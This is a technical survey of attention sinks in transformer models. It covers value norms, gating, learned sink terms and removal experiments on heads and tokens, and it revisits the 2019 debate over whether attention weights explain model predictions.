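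Attention blends information between positions, and in a deep model with a long input the vectors at different positions may become too similar. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the purpose of sinks is to limit this over-mixing, since a head that attends to the first token leaves the other tokens largely unblended. *Why do LLMs Attend to First Token?*, the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of their work, reports that in tests on Google's Gemma 7B the start marker slowed the spread of a small change in the input from one token to the others. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, instead describe sinks as fixed reference points that give the model a stable coordinate system, and find that they appear in the earliest stages of training.

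Most of these accounts are compatible because they explain different aspects of sinks. The causal mask makes the first position easy to identify, gradient descent turns a small advantage into a strong sink, and the model may benefit from less mixing. None of these is sufficient alone. Many image models develop sinks without a causal mask, so the mask can explain where a sink forms in a language model but not why sinks exist at all.

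### Sink rates and value norms in trained models

Peng and colleagues count a head as having a first-token sink if the first token receives more than 0.3 of its attention. By this measure, sinks appear in 94% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 96% in Llama-3.2-3B, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 87% in Mistral-7B. A head can meet this threshold without being idle, since one that gives the first token 0.35 of its attention still gives 0.65 to other tokens. At a weight of 0.3, the bound above would permit a sink value norm of 2.4 times Vmax, which is no restriction.

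Sink tokens usually have short value vectors. Guo and colleagues found that the start marker's value norm in Llama-3.1-8B was much smaller than the average for other tokens. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They found that certain image tokens also act as sinks in models whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. Their value norms were less than a tenth of the median for image tokens, and close to that of the text sink, usually the first token of the prompt.

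Even so, the text sink supplied between 0.38 and 0.66 of the length of the attention output in the four such models with strong image sinks. This can still fit the no-op account, because a sink can supply a large share of the output when the output is small. For example, if a sink has a value norm of 0.1, where an ordinary token has 1, and gets 0.74 of the attention, it adds a vector of length 0.074. If that is 0.66 of the output's length, the whole output is only about 0.11 long, so the head adds very little even though the sink supplies most of it.

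Fesser and colleagues looked for both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of image models from Meta. These models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a special token that summarises the image. The summary token is the main sink in early layers, and certain patches are the main sinks in deeper layers. Some heads have a sink on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never have one.

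The sinks in the largest DINOv2 model fell into two clusters when plotted by value norm and by the similarity of the vectors each adds at different positions. Sinks in the first cluster, mostly in early and middle layers, had less than 0.2 times the ordinary value norm. Sinks in the second, mostly in deeper layers, had ordinary value norms and added nearly the same vector at every position. These clusters match the no-op and broadcast sinks of the toy tasks, respectively.

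Interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the value vector of a no-op sink barely changed the model's final description of the image, whereas replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed it considerably. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value vector had a large effect, but replacing it with the value vector of a sink from a different image had a much smaller one, so most of what a broadcast sink adds is the same from image to image. Although the message depended on the input in the toy task, "broadcast" sinks in the trained model may often add a fixed offset, which affects later layers but carries little information about the particular image.

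### The exception in Gemma 4

In Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, a sink can have the usual cause but an unusual effect. Zhang, Martin and colleagues define an image sink as an image token that lies outside the object the question asks about and receives at least 100 times the average attention per image token. In seven of the ten models they tested, these sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image.

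They found that an image token becomes a sink when its key points in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key. In the four full-attention models with strong image sinks, copying the text sink's key onto eight random image tokens gave those tokens 91% to 97% of the attention on the image. Removing that direction from the keys of existing sinks reduced their share to zero, though in one model this required setting the keys' component along that direction to a typical value instead of zero. Since a token's value vector is separate from its key, two sinks can draw attention for the same reason and still have very different effects.

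Most of Gemma 4's layers, for example, use a sliding window. On the test images, the question comes too far after the start of the prompt for those layers to attend from it to the text sink, so a few image tokens act as sinks instead.

| Models | Sinks' share of attention on the image | Length of the sinks' contribution relative to the full output | Cosine between outputs with and without the sinks |
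| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four full-attention models | 0.29 to 0.77 | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.98 or more |
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 0.02 to 0.67 |

The Gemma 4 sinks have value vectors of ordinary size. In the layers where the sinks are strongest, they supply most of the attention output, although other tokens cancel part of this. In the smallest version, removing the sinks' contribution left an output almost at right angles to the original.

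To test whether the image sinks substitute for an unreachable text sink, Zhang, Martin and colleagues shrank the images until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The share of the question's attention that went to the image fell from 0.51–0.60 to 0.14–0.19, and 0.37–0.49 now went to the text before the image. This supports their explanation, but the smaller images were also coarser, so the shift may not be due only to fitting the prompt inside the window. The text sink itself also received little of the attention that moved.

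It's less clear how much Gemma 4's answers depend on these sinks. Editing the sinks' keys changed the 12-billion-parameter version's predictions substantially on one set of images and hardly at all on another, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues have not explained the difference. The edit was also a weak test because it left most of the sinks' attention in place. The measurements do establish that these tokens dominate the output of their layers, but not whether the tokens carry details of the image or, like many of the broadcast sinks in DINOv2, add much the same vector every time.

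### Sinks that tag other tokens

The no-op account also doesn't easily explain why some models have several sinks in one text. A head needs only one token with a tiny value vector to add almost nothing, so a second seems unnecessary. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that later sinks label groups of tokens through a mechanism they call "catch, tag, release". Certain tokens attend to a sink (catch), the head adds the same vector to each of them (tag), and they continue through the residual stream (release), where later layers can identify them by that vector.

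The paper proves that a two-layer model can use this mechanism to average only the numbers that come after a separator. For the sequence 7, 9, separator, 2, 4, the answer is 3. Each token has one entry for its number and one for a tag. In the first layer, the 2 and the 4 give nearly all their attention to the separator, which adds a very large amount to their tag entries and leaves their number entries unchanged. The 7 and the 9 cannot attend to the separator because it comes later, so they get no tag. In the second layer, the last token divides its attention equally among the tagged tokens and gives almost none to the others, so its output is the average of 2 and 4.

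This first-layer stripe makes the answer possible, though it looks like a no-op because nearly all the weight falls on a separator with no meaning of its own. It is a broadcast sink in the terms used above, but only tokens after the separator receive the information.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan examined Phi-3 Medium, a language model Microsoft released in 2024. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and the head's outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token attended to. The grouping was still visible in layer 17. A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that the tags contain meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. This result comes from probing, or training a simple classifier to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the tags contain the information but not that later layers use it, so the finding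 supports a predictive claim but not yet a causal one.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan suggest that the no-op account is correct for the first token and the tagging account is correct for sinks that appear later and depend on the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, by Wong, Zhang and colleagues, identifies "secondary" sinks that differ fundamentally from the first-token kind. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports that a hallucination detector depended mainly on sinks with large value norms, even though it took only attention maps as input.

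An analyst who discards every attention sink as noise can lose information. If a full stop gets 0.9 of the attention from the sentence that follows it, the head may be idle, or it may be marking that sentence for later layers. Ignoring the full stop and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 is sensible if the head is idle, but would leave out the head's main function if it is marking the sentence.

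### Gates and learned sink terms

Some recent models have a built-in way to silence a head, so they do not need an attention sink to do so. This changes both how their attention maps look and what the weights mean.

Gated attention multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. Fesser and colleagues trained one vision transformer with gates and one without. Under a loose counting rule, gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 to 0.00 per image but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. Under a strict rule, no-op sinks were nearly absent from the ungated model, so only the increase in broadcast sinks was clear. The comparison used only one model of each kind, and language models may respond differently. Still, it shows that giving a model another way to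 silence its heads can increase the stripes on its heat maps.

Gating also means that a head can give a token a large attention weight and still add little to the output. Suppose one head gives an instruction 0.6 of its attention with a gate of 0.02, and another gives it 0.1 with a gate of 0.9. If the value norms are equal, the instruction contributes 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 through the first head and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 through the second. The second contribution is more than seven times as large, although its cell on the heat map is much fainter. In an ungated model, analysts could often recognize an idle head by the bright column under the first token, but an idle head in a gated model can have an attention map that looks like an active head's.

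A learned sink term works inside the softmax. The model learns an extra score b for each head, and this score takes a share of the attention without belonging to any token:

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₙ exp(sₙ))

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a term of this kind. It has the same effect as adding a token whose value vector is exactly zero. With token scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a learned score b of 4, the three tokens get weights of 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.83 adds nothing to the head's output. If another query gives the same tokens scores of 5, 4 and 3, they get 0.80 between them. The head can therefore contribute little for one query and much more for another, even though b is the same for both.

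In such a model the weights on the real tokens no longer sum to 1, and their total shows how much weight went to the learned term instead. Plotting software that rescales each row to sum to 1 would erase that information. A detector threshold set on an ordinary model, such as "less than 0.07 on the instruction", would also not transfer to this one, since the missing weight may have gone to a first-token sink in the ordinary model and to the learned term in this one.

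Adding dedicated sink tokens has a smaller effect. Some vision transformers include registers, extra tokens that stand for no part of the image. Fesser and colleagues found that registers in DINOv2 took over most of the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most registers had short value vectors and behaved like no-op sinks, while a smaller group behaved like broadcast sinks. The stripe in the attention map had moved to a different column, but the attention weights still could not reveal which of the two computations produced it.

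## Removal tests of weights, value norms and head outputs

When attention weights, value norms and head outputs disagree about which parts of a model matter, researchers can delete the parts that each measure ranks lowest and see how much worse the model gets. A better measure lets them delete more before performance falls. Measures that use the value vectors generally do better in these tests, but the margin varies a lot between models, and attention sinks complicate the result.

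### Early evidence from BERT and machine translation

BERT's input has a separator token at the end of each passage. An earlier analysis found that separators, full stops and commas receive very large attention weights, yet changing the weights on separators had little effect on BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues re-examined this with the weighted norm, which multiplies each attention weight by the value norm. On 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, the separators contributed little, because heads that attended to them heavily tended to give them short value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and value norm was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

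In BERT, common words had short value vectors and rare words had long ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its value norm was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of words such as "the" mostly through their value vectors, which an attention heat map doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a German-to-English translation model and tried to use its attention to identify which German word corresponds to each English word. They compared the results with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with weighted norms. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. For the model's results, they matched each English word with the German word the model drew on while taking the English word as input. When they instead used the German word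 it drew on while producing the English word, the error rates were 47.7% with attention weights and 41.4% with weighted norms.

However, vector length alone did not identify a good layer. The layer with the largest average weighted norm had the lowest error under the first matching method (25.0%) but an error of 83.0% under the second.

Neither experiment removed anything from a model. The first compared two descriptions of the same sum, and the second used human alignments as its standard. A measure could match human judgments about which words correspond and still be wrong about which words the translation depended on.

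### Which heads a model can do without

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this by deleting whole heads. They took 14 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and scored every head in six ways. Two scores use only attention weights: the average weight on the first token, and the entropy of the weights, which is low when each token attends to only a few others. Two use value norms: the first token's, and the average over all tokens. The last two use the length of the head's output: the average over all tokens, and the length at the last token, where the model picks its answer. Dividing each score by its average over the heads in the same layer gives six more.

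The test used MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For each question, the researchers scored the heads, set the outputs of those past a threshold to zero, and recorded the model's answer, so the deleted heads could differ between questions. They tried seven thresholds per score, aiming to delete at most about 30% of the heads. The table gives the largest percentage of heads that each approach could delete while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model's.

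| Model | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores | Best score overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.34 | 8.05 | First-token attention |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.87 | 13.04 | Average output, relative to layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56 | 17.11 | Average output, relative to layer |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01 | 10.97 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 8.34 | Average output, relative to layer |
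| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 1.70 | 18.95 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO | 2.14 | 20.60 | Average output, relative to layer |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46 | 19.54 | Average output, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.43 | 14.42 | Last-token output, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.55 | 7.49 | First-token attention |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.67 | 8.78 | Average output |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25 | 7.54 | Average output, relative to layer |
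| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.13 | 5.76 | Average value norm, relative to layer |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04 | 9.88 | First-token attention |
| Average | 4.61 | 12.18 | |

The averages exaggerate the gap, because the 12.18% uses the best of 11 scores for each model, while the first-token attention figure uses a single score. Using the same score for every model gives a fairer comparison. The average output length relative to the layer was the best score for eight of the 14 models, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that it reached 7.29% on a ninth, Qwen2.5-3B. Even if its result were 0% on the other five models, its average over all 14 would be 8.8%, nearly twice that of first-token attention.

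First-token attention did slightly better than every other score on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and beat them by 1.16 percentage points on Qwen2.5-14B. It did worst on the OLMo models. One likely reason is that OLMo models also use a sink later in the text, which a first-token score misses. Qwen2.5-7B often uses the second token as its sink. Some of the failure therefore comes from measuring the wrong token. But entropy detects attention concentrated on any few tokens, and it was not the best score for any model. This suggests that attention weights are a poor guide even with the right sink.

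The thresholds for attention also varied more between tests than those for relative output length. Flagging 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by first-token attention required a cutoff of 0.077 on MMLU, 0.109 on WinoGrande (a test of what pronouns refer to) and 0.265 on PIQA (a test of physical common sense). A head that puts 0.08 of its attention on the first token hardly has a sink there, yet it would count as idle on MMLU. The flagged heads were concentrated in later layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. For relative output length, the cutoffs were between 0.435 and 0.473 on all three tests, and the flagged heads were spread similarly over the layers.

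"Inactive" is a loose term under those cutoffs, because a head could count as inactive while its output was more than 40% as long as the layer's average. The model could answer about as many questions correctly with such heads deleted, but that doesn't show that their outputs were close to zero.

PIQA and WinoGrande gave similar averages. On PIQA, first-token attention could remove 10.01% of heads and the best other score could remove 21.38%. On WinoGrande, the figures were 6.90% and 14.45%. First-token attention removed more heads than the other scores in three models on PIQA and two on WinoGrande, but its results varied widely between benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, it could remove 11.04% of heads on MMLU, the best result for that model, but none on PIQA.

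All these tests use a single pass through the model to pick an answer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer generated text, where wrongly deleting one head could make the rest of the text worse. MMLU contains mostly factual questions, so a head that matters only for refusing harmful requests could look removable. A model might also need different heads for different inputs, as with the Llama 2 head that is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia.

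### Which tokens a model can do without

Cunningham and Cirone deleted tokens instead of heads in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B). For each head, they scored every token by its average importance to the positions after it, then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer. Zeroing the values in a layer left that layer's attention weights unchanged. If a measure of importance is good, removing its highest-scoring tokens should do a lot of damage and removing its lowest-scoring tokens should do little.

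They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the tokens that actually come next. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four measures came out in this order, from worst to best:

1. the raw attention weight;
2. the weighted norm;
3. the weighted norm divided by the length of the layer's output;
4. the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign.

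Adding the value norm helped, dividing by the output's length helped only slightly more, and adding direction helped the most. The ranking was largely the same on educational web pages, except that attention weights behaved differently at first when the top tokens were removed in tests on DeepSeek-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, using contribution weights also made it possible to delete more tokens before accuracy fell on MMLU and other question sets.

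Contribution weights predicted the damage from zeroing a token's value vector better than weighted norms did. Zeroing the vector changes the head's output by exactly that token's weighted vector, so the weighted norm is the size of the immediate change. If later layers were equally sensitive to changes in every direction, the weighted norm should predict the damage well. The better predictions from contribution weights suggest that changes along the direction of the output usually matter more than changes at right angles to it.

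Cunningham and Cirone normally remove the same percentage of tokens from each layer. When they instead ranked tokens across the whole model, contribution weights still did better in most cases, but by a smaller margin, and the results became erratic for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which both have several sinks.

In their main tests, Cunningham and Cirone protected sinks from removal by excluding any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start marker, because they wanted to know which meaningful tokens matter. In a separate test, they allowed sinks to be removed. Deleting the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse immediately, while deleting those with the largest contribution weights made them collapse more gradually.

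Cunningham and Cirone conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as the most critical tokens. But their own test counts a token as important if removing it does a lot of damage, and by that standard attention weights ranked the sinks correctly. Contribution weights are therefore better for ordinary tokens, but someone who wants to know which tokens a model cannot run without may get a different ranking. Contribution weights can't be relied on to find those tokens either. In Qwen3-8B, most of the measures ranked some sinks as unimportant, so deleting the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early.

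### Why shrinking a small vector does harm

Cunningham and Cirone examined why attention weight and contribution differ so much for the first token by comparing first tokens across the heads and positions of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weight alone accounted for 7.9% of the variation in contribution weight (R² = 0.079). The product of relative value norm and cosine accounted for 72.5%, and most of that came from the cosine, which accounted for 51.8% alone.

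They go too far in inferring that a first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. The contribution weight is by definition the attention weight times the other two factors, so attention always affects it. The low R² means that differences in attention explain little of the variation in contribution between first tokens.

Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. This was surprising because shortening the already short vector should do no damage if it were only a harmless place to send spare attention.

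Their explanation is that the first token's value vector, though short, points slightly against those of later tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2. Later tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. When a head spreads a little attention over many of them, they add up along their shared direction, whereas unrelated vectors would largely cancel. This gives the head's output a general drift that has little to do with any one token, and the sink's value vector subtracts some of it.

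For example, suppose 100 ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 1, and each pair has a cosine of 0.2. Their average has a length of √(0.2 + 0.8/100), or 0.46. If the cosine were 0, the length would be 0.10. Now suppose the head gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink with a value norm of 0.1 and divides the other 0.2 equally among the 100 tokens.

| | Along the shared direction | At right angles to it | Total length |
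| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens | 0.091 | 0 | 0.091 |
| Sink | −0.035 | 0.072 | 0.080 |
| Head output | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.091 |

The sink removes more than a third of the drift. Zeroing its value vector would leave the output's length at 0.091 but turn the output by about 52 degrees, so measuring only length would not reveal the change. Cunningham and Cirone saw a similar shift in a real head. The short outputs pointed away from the shared direction when the sink was present, and lined up with that direction when the sink's value vector was zeroed.

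Because of this opposition, the head with the most attention on its sink does not necessarily have the shortest output. In the example, the output is shortest, with a length of 0.081, when the sink gets about 0.88 of the attention. When the sink gets all of it, the output is the sink's own value vector, which has a length of 0.1. Cunningham and Cirone found the same kind of minimum in Llama-3.1-8B, which is another reason ranking heads by first-token attention can put them in the wrong order.

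It is less certain that losing this cancellation causes the rise in perplexity. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also zeroed the first token's value vector in two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They zeroed it first in every head, then only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.75.

| Model | Heads changed | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of nine tests |
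| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.42 | 87.64 | 70.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 50.27 | 87.57 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong sinks only | 75.46 | 87.87 | 70.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 79.05 | 82.41 | 66.91 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 74.67 | 81.73 | 65.90 |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong sinks only | 79.05 | 81.80 | 67.09 |

Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing every head "negligible", but in their own results the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, lost half of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing among four options would score 25%. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, so whether the heads can be removed depends heavily on the test.

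The rows for strong sinks support the no-op account, since the heads with the most attention on the first token worked without its value vector. The damage probably came from heads that attend to it less, but Fu and colleagues did not zero the vector in those heads alone. The harm might appear only when all heads change together. These results fit poorly with the idea that cancelling drift is the whole explanation, because with equal value norms, a sink would subtract most where it gets the most attention. The first token may have longer value vectors in the other heads, or it may do something else there.

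The sink may supply a constant. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that process several kinds of media, describes the sink's value vector as a shared bias that a head adds to every token's output. Strengthening this direction in the head outputs improved performance. Later layers adapt to such a constant during training, so removing it could do harm even if it carries no information about the text.

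Replacing the vector with its average, instead of with zero, would help to test this. For the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues describe, substituting such an average did much less harm than substituting an ordinary vector. If the same held for the first token in Qwen3, the drop in MMLU performance would show that the model depends on a familiar offset, not that it uses information from that token.

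Removing a sink can also have a different effect from removing the heads that attend to it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the first token can be important to the model as a whole even when many of the heads specialised in attending to it are expendable. Deleting one of those heads leaves the token available to every other head, whereas zeroing the token's value vector everywhere affects them all.

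### What value-aware measures still miss

Even a measure that correctly divides a layer's output among tokens can be wrong about a token's effect, because the later layers are not linear. Suppose two tokens each add 0.6 to some quantity, and a later feed-forward network responds only to the amount above 1. Together they produce a response of 0.2. Each token supplied half of the sum, but removing either one reduces the response to zero.

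The opposite happens when the response has a ceiling. If two tokens each add 1.5 and the response stops rising once the total reaches 1, removing either token changes nothing, but removing both does. This could easily happen with two copies of a planted command. Each copy would have a large contribution weight, but an analyst who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Removal tests run the later layers, which is their main advantage over measures of the sum. But the published tests average their results over many tokens or questions, so they cannot settle a claim about one instruction and one answer. Perplexity is averaged over a whole text, so it may hardly move if the removal changes only the one word that turns a refusal into an answer. Accuracy can stay within 1% while many answers change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong.

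Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, partly address this by combining the two approaches. They gave the model lists of numbers in which the differences between neighbours eventually repeat, so the next number is the last one plus an earlier difference. They copied each head's output from a run on one of these lists into a run on a list containing only the number 100, and measured how much this raised the probability of 100 plus the correct difference. They then multiplied that effect by a token's weighted norm in the same head to get the token's importance.

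The five highest-scoring tokens included the last number, the place where the repetition begins and the position that stores the difference to copy. Chowdhury and colleagues then swapped that position's key with the key of another high-scoring token to redirect attention. The swap raised the probability of the answer based on the wrong difference, but the correct answer remained more likely. The high-scoring tokens affect the prediction, but the score does not measure how much the prediction depends on attention to them. The score also multiplies every token in a head by the same causal effect, so a token with a long value vector can score highly in an influential head even if another token supplied the part that changed the answer.

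## Does behaviour follow when attention changes?

Removal tests delete what a token or a head adds to the output. A more direct test of a heat map is to change only the attention weights and see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers argued over this test in 2019, using models much simpler than today's chatbots, and have recently studied the same question in transformers.

### The 2019 dispute

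Most models in the dispute were small text classifiers built on a recurrent network. The network reads a text word by word, usually in both directions, and gives each word a vector that also contains information from surrounding words. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction, such as whether a film review is positive.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They first compared attention with gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, the average agreement was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. Attention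 showed similarly weak agreement with the effects of deleting words one at a time. Gradients and deletion effects agreed with each other considerably better.

Jain and Wallace then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the trained model attended mainly to the word "waste". Alternative weights emphasised "was" instead, but the output was still 0.01, so the model remained almost certain the review was negative. Shuffling the original weights at random changed this output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction for many texts in every dataset. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the model classed as describing a diabetic patient, where moving the attention did change the output.

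Working independently in the same year, Serrano and Smith (*Is Attention Interpretable?*) erased the most-attended item, which in their main models was a sentence, by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1. Across four datasets, this changed 9% to 14% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 2% to 5% for a random item. The most-attended sentence therefore mattered more than others, but erasing it usually left the decision unchanged. One reason is that documents repeat information, so a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

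Serrano and Smith also erased items one after another until the decision changed, once in order of attention and once in order of the gradient for each attention weight. In every model whose word vectors included information from surrounding words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights into a trained model separately for each text. A model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so it may be that no trained model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the prediction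 is a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same result, much as in the identifiability theorem.

They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. For news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones. Rearranging weights that the model doesn't need reveals little about attention in general. For the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so that dataset was a better test.

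To make the search fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On film reviews, the second model scored 0.906 and the original 0.902, and their attention weights diverged by an average of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. These alternative weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's but, unlike theirs, came from a trained model.

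Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler classifier that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with the second model's weights. The original weights must therefore pick out words that are informative on their own, but this does not show that the original model's predictions depended on attending to those words.

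The two sides were partly defending different claims. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies what produced the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter allowed that a merely plausible explanation can also be useful, and they agreed that their own results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that both positions rested mainly on experiments and lacked definitive theoretical support.

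Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered. Saliency methods measure each word's importance directly. One method multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's vector, and another deletes the word and runs the model again. Both cover the whole calculation from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step. Using attention takes slightly less computation, since a gradient requires one backward pass through the model.

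Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that saliency methods also have problems. Deleting a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange and not because the word was important. They also think attention's role inside a model is worth studying for its own sake, but they see no good argument for preferring attention when a developer wants to explain a prediction. They add that researchers can train a model to put little attention on words it demonstrably relies on.

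### Why recurrent classifiers tolerate new weights

In these classifiers, the final layer multiplies the averaged vector by fixed numbers, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. That sum equals the attention-weighted average of the sums each word's vector would give alone. Suppose three words in a negative review would give −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Any attention weights then produce an average between −4.7 and −4.5, and a probability between 0.009 and 0.011. The model could attend only to "waste" or only to "was" and still classify the review as negative, because the recurrent network has already spread the evidence to every word's vector.

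If this is the main reason, attention should be a better guide in models that do not mix the words beforehand. Jain and Wallace tested such a model and found agreement of about 0.65 between attention and gradients on both film reviews and newsgroup posts. In Serrano and Smith's tests without mixing, ranking items by attention identified the decisive ones about as well as ranking by gradient, and sometimes better. Much of the 2019 criticism of attention therefore applies to reading a weight on a mixed vector as a weight on the original word.

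The same warning applies to the later layers of transformers, but the finding that models work with almost any attention weights is less likely to carry over. A classifier with two possible answers can average vague evidence from the whole text, but a language model that has to repeat a name must get it from a specific place in the text. Bastings and Filippova cite earlier work in which equal weights badly damaged a translation model, whereas random weights hardly affected text classification.

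### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya changed the attention weights of four generative models: GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They wanted to know whether articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model carry information along a sentence, and whether more attention to these function words would help it do this better.

Dangal and Shakya first measured how attention declines with distance. Averaged over all heads and layers, GPT-2's attention to the token 50 positions back was 90% lower than to the token 5 positions back. At a distance of exactly 100, the curves jumped, and the smaller Llama's attention was 3.7 times its value at distance 5. This happened because the sampling procedure had placed the first token of the text, which is an attention sink, at that distance. A reader who saw only the raw curve might have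 concluded that the model had a special use for text 100 tokens back. Dangal and Shakya left that distance out of their analysis. They also point out that part of the general decline follows from the sum-to-one rule.

The intervention added a constant δ to the score of every function word, in every head and layer, before the softmax. With δ = 2, average attention to function words five positions back rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in the smaller Llama (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

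The results did not show a consistent benefit.

| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at distances of 10–30, average loss of 0.3 points at 40–90 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 points |

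Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not determine it. In their view, a function word helps through the information its vector has accumulated, so extra attention to that vector adds little. This would explain why turning up attention to existing function words did not help GPT-2's predictions, even though inserting commas at clause boundaries did less damage than inserting random words. A new comma gives the model another vector to compute, whereas turning up attention only changes how much later tokens draw on the vectors already there.

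Their experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results were at distances of 40 to 90. They acknowledge that a sink might have absorbed the change at those longer distances. The largest loss in the bigger Llama also occurred at δ = 0.1, a much smaller change than the one they checked.

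Even the confirmed shift, an increase of 16% to 24%, is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4. If function words held half of a head's attention, this would raise their share to 88%, an increase of about three quarters. The increase would be as small as the confirmed one if they already held about 80%, but that share seems too high for models whose first token takes so much of the attention. The intervention may have moved less attention than adding 2 should have.

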